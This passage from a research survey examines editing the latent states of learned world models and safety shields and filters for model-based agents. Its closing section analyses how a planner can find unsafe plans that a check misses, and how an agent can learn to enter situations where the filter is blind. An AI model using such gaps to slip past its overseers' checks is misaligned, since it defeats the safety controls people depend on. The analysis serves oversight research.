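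| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

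The perfect scores for the paddle and the score display are weak evidence about the world models, because a linear probe can read both from raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, but their controls are weaker than they look. A probe that learned nothing should score about 0, so −0.5 with shuffled labels means that the probes overfitted their training frames. Overfitting may also explain some of the failure on raw pixels and on the untrained model, since the pixels certainly contain the ball's position. Zhang also doesn't report splitting the data by whole episodes.

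In IRIS, a probe on the network that produces the tokens already predicts the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02. In DIAMOND, R² is as low as −1.45 in the early layers but 0.81 at the narrowest point of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe scores −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so an edit along a linear direction would make little sense there. Probes predict the ball's position better in Pong for both models, with even linear probes reaching 0.97 and 0.98. Zhang describes the representations as approximately linear, which fits IRIS and the narrowest part of DIAMOND, but not all of DIAMOND's layers.

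For the edits, Zhang took the hidden state **h** in layer 5 of IRIS while it predicted Breakout, and shifted it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the size of the shift. The KL divergence between the original and shifted predictions of the next token measured the effect. It grew with the size of the shift, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every variable, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations functionally.

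The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because almost any direction would probably produce it. For small shifts in any direction that affects the prediction, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift's length. Evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, and Zhang's correlations for the ball and the paddle are also 0.97. The shifts were probably small enough for this approximation to apply, since the largest changed the prediction by a KL of only 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. The paper reports no shifts of the same length along random directions. A more useful test is whether the predicted ball moves.

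Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball, because the paddle shift had about 16 times the effect. But a shift of 40 along a unit vector can change one variable by a few pixels and another by half the screen, depending on the size of the probe's weights. Comparing the effects of a ten-pixel change in each would be fairer.

Zhang found that IRIS's 40 attention heads, which decide which tokens to draw on, concentrate on different parts of the screen. Zhang also replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random code, and the tokens ranked in nearly the same order of importance under all three replacements. Replacing the token that covers part of the score and bricks had the largest effect, with a KL above 1, at least 500 times the effect of the largest ball shift. In Breakout, a token's importance correlated with its distance from the ball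 at about 0.56. Read literally, this means that tokens further from the ball mattered more, which seems to conflict with Zhang's claim that tokens containing objects are the important ones.

None of these tests involved an agent choosing actions. The policies in IRIS and DIAMOND take images as input, so a shift inside the world model would affect the agent's play only if the policy then trained on the altered predictions.

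### Edits that the model carries forward

Liu and Chen (2026) ran a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their simulator has two discs that move and collide in a flat arena. Their world model is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers, similar in role to Dreamer's h. They edit the hidden state once, to change the speed of one disc along one axis, then let the model run for 12 steps without observations or further edits. They get the correct answer by rerunning the simulator with the changed speed.

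To construct an edit, they show the model the same history twice, once with the disc's real speed and once with the changed speed, and subtract the two hidden states. From 1,024 such differences, they extract the few directions that account for most of the variation. Given the true state of the discs and the requested change, a linear formula then computes how far to move along each direction. At test time, it does this without access to the hidden state that the changed speed would have produced.

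Four was the smallest number of directions they tried that passed their criteria. They then kept the whole procedure unchanged and applied it to three newly trained models. They required at least 80% of test cases to pass every criterion, separately for trajectories without collisions and for a set in which the discs would have collided. Two of the models met this requirement. The third met it on the collision set, but only 71% of its test cases passed on the trajectories without collisions. Random edits of the same length failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment also failed to reproduce the result.

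These controls mattered when Liu and Chen tried to move a disc instead of changing its speed. The edited models always passed the basic accuracy test, but so did models with no edit or a random edit, because small changes of position made too little difference for the test to detect. Zhang's experiment lacks this kind of check. Liu and Chen point out that their failure doesn't mean the hidden state lacks the position or that no position edit could work.

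An edit also spreads quickly through the hidden state. In a linear approximation that Liu and Chen fitted to the network, only 2 to 3% of an edit's strength remained in the four directions where it began after one step. An overseer could therefore start a change through those directions but couldn't track it or reverse it later using them alone.

Liu and Chen trained the main models on trajectories with edited speeds as well as normal ones, an advantage an ordinary agent wouldn't have. They also trained models on normal trajectories only, but did not test the four-direction edits on those models. The formula needs the simulator's true state, which a probe would have to supply elsewhere. No agent was acting in the environment, so the results don't show that a planner would have used the changed speed.

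A smaller experiment on LeWorldModel gives some idea of how a model trained without such edits responds to them. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli tried to move the objects in Push-T, a task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target, by shifting the encoder's activations along a direction, copying activations from another frame, and changing features found by a sparse autoencoder. To measure the result on ten fixed frames, orikabeli used five small networks trained to read the objects' positions from the latent state. The first two methods changed the arm's position reading with limited side effects, by 60 to 340 pixels in the case of the shifts. The sparse autoencoder method failed, and no method changed the block's reading without changing the arm's almost as much.

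The post attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it. This is plausible but untested, and the post proposes testing it on frames that place the arm and block independently. The small networks read the block's position accurately from unedited frames, so the latent state contains it in some form. A probe could read the block's horizontal position in the encoder's early layers (R² of 0.73), but edits became selective only around the tenth of twelve layers. A layer where a variable is easy to read may therefore be a poor place to change it. The evidence comes from one person's weekend project, which tested only the encoder, not the model's predictions or planner.

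A cleaner way to measure an edit's effect is to start two runs from the same saved state. *Do-JEPA* (2026) does this for actions. It saves a simulator's full state, then runs it forward once with an action and once with a reference action, so any difference comes from the action alone. In its synthetic benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters the latent state, and another model sent every action into a part of the state that should have held irrelevant detail. Someone who planned an edit assuming that low prediction error meant an orderly latent state would have changed the wrong thing. The same method would work for edits, with one run edited and the other not, if the simulator's random numbers are also held fixed.

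For comparisons inside the model, the toolkit by Challagundla and colleagues replays a recorded trajectory while overwriting chosen activations, and caches the predicted future that results. It scores a repair by how much of the gap it closes between a damaged run and a clean one:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

where m is whatever quantity the researcher measures. The toolkit limits the score to between 0 and 1. An edit that made things worse would therefore score 0, the same as one that did nothing, and one that overshot the target by a factor of three would score a perfect 1. Anyone using it to judge a safety edit should record the unlimited score.

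### Changing what Dreamer remembers and does

Most of the work above edits predictions, but Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) edit an agent's behaviour in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of weights that can do the task alone, in the parts of DreamerV3 that store and use memory. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept the full task performance, and they appeared early in training. The researchers then used the circuits to guide gradient-based changes to the trained agent, and report an average success rate of 90% in changing its behaviour.

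A change to the weights persists across steps, so the overseer doesn't need to repeat it as they would an edit to a latent state. How impressive 90% is depends on how often the same procedure succeeds with a random set of weights of the same size, and on how much of the agent's other behaviour survives. Keeping only the weights in a circuit improved agents that had not finished training, so choosing which weights to keep can add skill, much as training does. A circuit that performs the task may therefore not show how the complete network performs it.

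There is also direct evidence that DreamerV3 acts on a changed memory. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, adjust h at every step before the agent acts, without retraining anything. The agent encodes the current frame, then imagines λ steps ahead using its own actor. The method calculates how uncertain that imagined future is and moves h a small step in the direction that reduces the uncertainty. The encoder then recomputes z from the new h and the same frame. After several rounds, the actor chooses its action from the revised state, and the revised h carries over to the next step. A penalty keeps z from moving far from its first estimate:

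$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z^0 \mid h^0, x)\,\|\,q(z^i \mid h^i, x)\,]\big)$$

where x is the current frame, the superscript 0 marks the original state and i the state after i rounds.

One measure of uncertainty is the gap between Dreamer's two distributions for z along the imagined path, with decoded frames replacing the future frames. The other is the disagreement among several small networks that predict z from h. With the first measure, Dreamer's reconstructions became more accurate over whole episodes in two 3D navigation tasks and slightly more accurate in the Atari game Alien. In one navigation task, imagining eight steps ahead barely changed the reconstruction of the current frame but improved reconstructions later in the episode. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that the revised memory made the actor choose different actions, which took the agent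 to places its model represented more accurately.

The effect on task scores is less clear. In a fourth task, built in the Miniworld simulator, the ordinary agent averaged 0.68 and the two revised agents averaged 0.66 and 0.67. Benfeghoul and colleagues emphasise that the method helps when the ordinary agent does badly. In the 17% of episodes where the ordinary agent scored below 0.5, it averaged 0.19, while the revised agents averaged 0.60 and 0.57.

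But selecting episodes by the ordinary agent's score would produce this pattern even if the revision did nothing useful. Any change that sends the agent along a different path can improve an episode that happened to go badly or worsen one that went well. The published averages imply that in the third of episodes where the ordinary agent scored at least 0.90, it averaged about 0.94, while the version that reduces disagreement averaged about 0.73. The revised agent scored roughly the same whether the ordinary one had done well or badly. Comparing the revision with a random change to h of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from the direction of the change. Selection is a less likely explanation for the better scores of agents with little training on one navigation task, although the rollout length in that comparison was chosen as the best after the results were known.

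The method matters to an overseer mainly because the same gradient steps that push h towards predictable futures could push it towards any outcome the model can score. Benfeghoul and colleagues propose adding the critic's predictions as a form of planning. In such an agent, correcting the critic would influence the next action without retraining the actor.

### Has anyone redirected a latent planner?

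No one appears to have published an experiment in which editing a latent state or a value inside MuZero's or TD-MPC2's planner led the agent to pursue a different goal. Two 2026 papers come closest, using different approaches.

*Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) edits the imagined states of a frozen driving planner, which uses a world model to predict the result of each of several candidate trajectories. Real cars don't follow a planned trajectory exactly, because the controller that turns it into steering and braking makes errors. A small added network therefore estimates how a particular controller will behave and corrects only the part of the latent state that describes the car. The size of the correction is limited, and a learned gate can reduce it to zero. The frozen dynamics then carry the corrected state forward. The edit can change which candidate looks best, but its purpose is to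 make the predictions more accurate while keeping the planner's existing goal.

The other paper, *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), redirects behaviour towards a chosen outcome without a search. It studies a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The model generates a latent plan first and then the movements. The paper compares applying the same steering signal to the plan and to the movements, with the same tasks, layouts and action network. Steering the plan produced the commanded behaviour more often than steering the movements in 38 of 40 layouts that were not used in training. Steering had almost no effect in a comparison model whose plan is a single fixed output instead of a sample from a distribution.

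Whether this would carry over to MuZero is uncertain. Its latent plan is a tree that it recomputes for every move, so there is no single vector to steer. The nearest equivalent is the root, and an edit there would change the predicted rewards, the values and the policy prior together, since all of them depend on it. But the edited root may be a state that the encoder never produces, and the dynamics function would then have to unroll from a state unlike those it was trained on. The trees that Guei and colleagues decoded already contained positions that can't occur on a board, even though each search had started from a real one.

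## Can a check on imagined states keep an agent within limits?

An overseer who can't reliably edit an agent's plan could block the actions it leads to. In shielding, a separate program checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break a rule. Early shields needed a hand-written model of the environment, or access to its simulator, to predict an action's effects. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) instead used a Dreamer agent's own world model, an approach they call latent shielding.

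The method starts with labels. At every step of training, the environment reports whether the agent has just broken a stated rule, such as "never enter a red square". The world model gets one extra network, which learns to predict this label from the latent state. Before each action, the shield unrolls the model N times from the current latent state, beginning with the proposed action and continuing with the agent's own policy plus a little noise. If $L_n$ is 1 when rollout n contains a predicted violation and 0 otherwise, the shield overrides the action when

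$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n > \epsilon$$

It then tries the other actions until one passes, and picks at random if none does.

He and colleagues tested the shield on a grid that the agent receives as an image, in episodes of 500 steps. On a fixed grid, violations per episode fell from 2.25 to 0.30, and on newly generated grids from 33.7 to 4.5. Reward rose in both cases. An agent whose shield used the real simulator had no violations, so the learned shield's remaining violations probably come from errors in the learned model or from sampling too few rollouts. Violations during training fell much less, from 15,309 to 14,018 on the generated grids, because the classifier has to be trained on violations before it can predict them. The researchers switched the shield on gradually, since an untrained classifier may label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

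Even with a perfect model, the shield can let a risky action through because it samples only a few rollouts. In a second task, a car races towards a cliff edge, and the shield samples ten six-step rollouts with a threshold of 0.15. It therefore overrides an action only if at least two rollouts end in a fall. An action that leads to a fall 20% of the time would pass 38% of checks.

### Longer look-ahead in Atari

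Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method with DreamerV3 and 512 rollouts per action. Their model predicts a cost for each latent state, which should be zero unless the agent has broken a rule. Each rollout imagines 15 steps, and two safety critics estimate the cost that follows, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. An action passes if at least 99% of the rollouts look safe, so six bad rollouts out of 512 block it. If an action is blocked, a backup policy trained in imagination solely to minimise cost takes over.

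The table compares ordinary DreamerV3, the shielded agent, and a DreamerV3 agent that has no shield but receives a penalty for costs during training. Each agent had one training run of 10 million steps per game.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty only | Best score, no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 → 44,467 |
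| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 → 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 → 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 → 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 → 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97% in Kung Fu Master but only 21% in Enduro, where the rule is not to crash the car. Rainbow, an agent without a world model or a shield, crashed 108,000 times, fewer than the shielded agent did. The higher scores in three games also depend on the choice of rules. Losing energy in Kung Fu Master breaks the rule and also hurts the score, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that reward and safety won't always align.

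They also prove a guarantee. If the model is accurate enough, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability 1 − δ, provided that the number of rollouts m satisfies

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

"Accurate enough" means that in every state, the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε/n, where n is the look-ahead. With Goodall and Belardinelli's settings of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model's probability for any event in the next step could be off by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even with a model this accurate, 512 rollouts give a δ of about 0.25, so the bound could fail for one check in four. Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy condition strong and suggest that it may be needed only in states relevant to safety. A model that loses track of the ball in Pong is unlikely to meet the condition even in those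 states. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and actions.

### Costs inside the planner

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also adds a cost predictor to DreamerV3, but uses it to choose actions instead of vetoing them. In one version, the actor trains in imagination on reward minus a weighted cost, and the weight rises while the agent exceeds its cost limit. Another version plans before every action. It samples many action sequences and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences are within the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences around the ones it kept and repeats.

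Huang and colleagues tested both versions in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots have to reach a goal or push a box without touching hazards. Across five tasks with camera input, the version that trains the actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on the first Dreamer, with 94.3% less cost, the penalty for touching hazards. The reward matters because a robot that stood still would have no cost. The planning version did better where obstacles moved, and the trained actor did better at pushing a box because that requires a precise strategy the planner seldom found.

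### Filters on real robots

A classifier that recognises a failure may do so too late. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever the robot does next, although none has fallen yet. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, handle this with a method from control theory. They train a classifier ℓ that is positive on safe latent states and negative on failures, then learn a safety value V in the model's imagination:

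$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the imagined state after action a. V is the lowest score the robot will reach from z onward if it acts as safely as it can. If the best it can do is pass through states scoring 1, 0.4 and −0.5, V is −0.5 from the start, and no later success can raise it. A negative V therefore means that the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The filter imagines one step with the proposed action and lets it through if V stays above a small margin. Otherwise, a safety policy, trained to keep V high, takes over.

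In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the correct answer for every state. The filter, working from images, matched those answers almost as well as one given the car's true position (F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect). In another simulation, a robot lifts a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they lay flat. The filter reduced failures from 18 in 50 attempts to 10. The DreamerV3 policy it supervised had already been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, so the filter prevented failures that reward training had not.

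The researchers then built a filter for a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 in which the grasp spilled sweets. They trained a policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag so that it would reliably spill sweets from an open one. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four lost a single sweet. The same filter did not interfere with a careful policy. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from M&M bags, which are stiffer.

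### A hazard missing from the latent state

A check on latent states can respond only to what those states contain. Training may give the model no reason to keep information about a hazard, as with the vase, or the observations may never show the hazard. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the second case with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one Dreamer model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images. With infrared, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials.

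The classifier's overall accuracy could have hidden this problem. A linear probe on the camera images labelled 87% of frames correctly, but most frames were safe, so a probe that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. Averaging the accuracy on safe frames and on unsafe frames gives 63% for the camera probe and 98% for the infrared probe, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues also estimated that the camera removed 22% of the uncertainty about the label and infrared removed 80%.

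In the second task, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and the camera shows a spill only once it happens. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The bottle had been empty in half of the training trajectories, so a model uncertain whether the bottle was full should have put the risk of a steep pour closer to one half. A model that also received touch readings from the gripper, which reflect the bottle's weight, made this mistake once.

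One remedy is to train the model to keep the hazard variable. For the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared images during training and only the camera afterwards. This can work because the camera shows how long a pan has been on the heat, and the model's memory can learn to use that information. The camera gives no such clue about whether an opaque bottle is full, so they instead adjusted the robot's caution to the model's measured accuracy at predicting spills. Both remedies made the robot safer and more conservative.

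Adding a label predictor to the world model, as He and colleagues did, may not be enough for the latent state to retain information about a hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters in a task where a robot pushes a ball past a block. The first reads the planner's own latent state, the second a latent state trained jointly with a label predictor, and the third a separate latent state for safety. The test uses pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one and hazardous in the other. In the first two latent states, almost every safe action fell into the same region as a hazardous one, so a filter would have to reject both. In the separate state, fewer than half of the safe actions did. After calibration, the third filter rejected about half as many safe actions as either of the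 others.

Huang and colleagues found that how well SafeDreamer reduced cost depended heavily on the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state. Since an ordinary MuZero has no reconstruction loss, a cost predictor attached to it would probably work less well, though none of these studies tested one.

Even with a good latent state, a filter covers only the failures somebody has labelled, and Nakamura and colleagues' filter needs a newly trained V for each additional rule. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many rules by treating random images from the training data as failures. At run time, the user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the filter steers the agent away from latent states that are too similar to it. This would let an overseer add the broken vase afterwards, but if the latent state omits the vase, images of a broken vase and a whole one specify the same rule.

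### A safe outcome that exists only in the model

The second problem can arise even if the latent state includes the hazard, because the model may mispredict what happens near it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a car that must avoid a rectangular zone absent from the training data. When the model simulated the car driving into the zone, the next frame showed the car in a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such rollouts would treat the zone as safe.

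Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter treated a crash as inevitable if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. These errors reduce performance, but an overseer would notice them sooner, since the filter overrides harmless actions.

Seo and colleagues add an uncertainty penalty. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. If u is this disagreement and $\epsilon$ a threshold, the new safety score is

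$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where κ is a scaling constant. A transition that the networks disagree about now counts as a failure, so the safety value and the safety policy avoid it as they would avoid a spill.

The measure has to consider the action as well as the state. In one test with the car, the training data did not include the hazard. An estimate of how unusual the predicted state looked detected only 56% of the unsafe states, because an imagined car that has jumped to safety looks normal. An estimate based on the state and action together detected 87%, and the disagreement measure detected 95%. The threshold matters as much, since raising it by 0.3 reduced detection from 95% to 43%.

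In a harder simulated task, a robot pulls out the middle block of a stack of three. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of 1,000 attempts, a filter without the uncertainty penalty in 30%, and the full filter in 20%. But the full filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% without the penalty, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1%. Seo and colleagues also used the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer towers fell with the penalty than without it.

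Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit how often the filter flags familiar transitions. The guarantee therefore covers false alarms but not missed hazards. They also point out that a model can be wrong about transitions similar to its training data, where the networks may all make the same mistake.

### A planner that searches against the check

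Suppose a check misses each unsafe plan with probability 2%, and the misses are independent. A single unsafe plan then passes 2% of the time. If a planner tries 100 unsafe plans, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A check that misses 2% of unsafe plans will, on average, pass two out of every 100. If an unsafe shortcut earns more than any safe route, a planner that ranks the passing plans by reward will choose one of those two. A 2% miss rate is realistic for a good check. On the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues' filter classified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe, even with a world model trained on plenty of data for a simple problem. SafeDreamer's planning version is vulnerable because it discards plans by predicted cost and then ranks the rest by predicted reward. Its low costs in Safety-Gymnasium show that the problem needn't be severe in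 practice, at least when the planner uses a few rounds of sampling in familiar surroundings.

Real misses are correlated, because the same blind spot in the latent state affects every plan that depends on it. This alone makes the 87% too high. If the check misses every unsafe plan in 2% of situations and none in the rest, the average miss rate is still 2%, but a search of 100 unsafe plans gets one through in only 2% of situations. In a less extreme case, the check misses 20% of unsafe plans in a tenth of situations and none elsewhere. The average is again 2%, and the search gets an unsafe plan through in about 10% of situations.

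These lower figures hold only if the situations come up at a fixed rate. An agent that gets more reward in situations where the check misses hazards will learn to enter them, just as planners seek out errors in predicted values. SafeDreamer's planner also samples each round of plans around the best ones from the previous round, so if one unsafe plan passes, the next round contains similar plans, which probably pass for the same reason. A second check with the same 2% miss rate would reduce the chance that one of the 100 plans passes both to about 4% if the misses were independent, but it adds almost nothing if both checks read a latent state that lacks the hazard. Correlated misses therefore make a breach less likely in a randomly chosen situation, but easier to repeat and harder to prevent by adding checks.

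The check can be kept out of the planner's objective if the planner searches for reward alone and a filter examines only the action it finally proposes, without passing any result back. Because the filter then judges only one plan, its chance of missing an unsafe plan stays nearer the 2% measured in testing. Goodall and Belardinelli's design comes close to this, since the task policy trains on reward alone. He et al. instead give the agent a negative reward whenever the shield intervenes. This is meant to make interventions rarer, but the agent can achieve that either by avoiding danger or by finding dangerous actions that the shield doesn't recognise. In MuZero, checking only the final move would keep the check out of the objective, but removing branches that fail it during the search would not.

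Keeping the filter separate from the agent also has a drawback. An agent that never learns from the filter's vetoes keeps proposing the same forbidden actions, so the backup policy has to handle most of the difficult moments. That policy also comes from a search, since V takes the maximum over actions and so favours those whose safety the model overestimates. In the block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues found that the filter without the uncertainty penalty proposed unsafe actions for this reason. A filter's safety policy therefore needs protection against model errors even if the filter stays outside the agent's planner.
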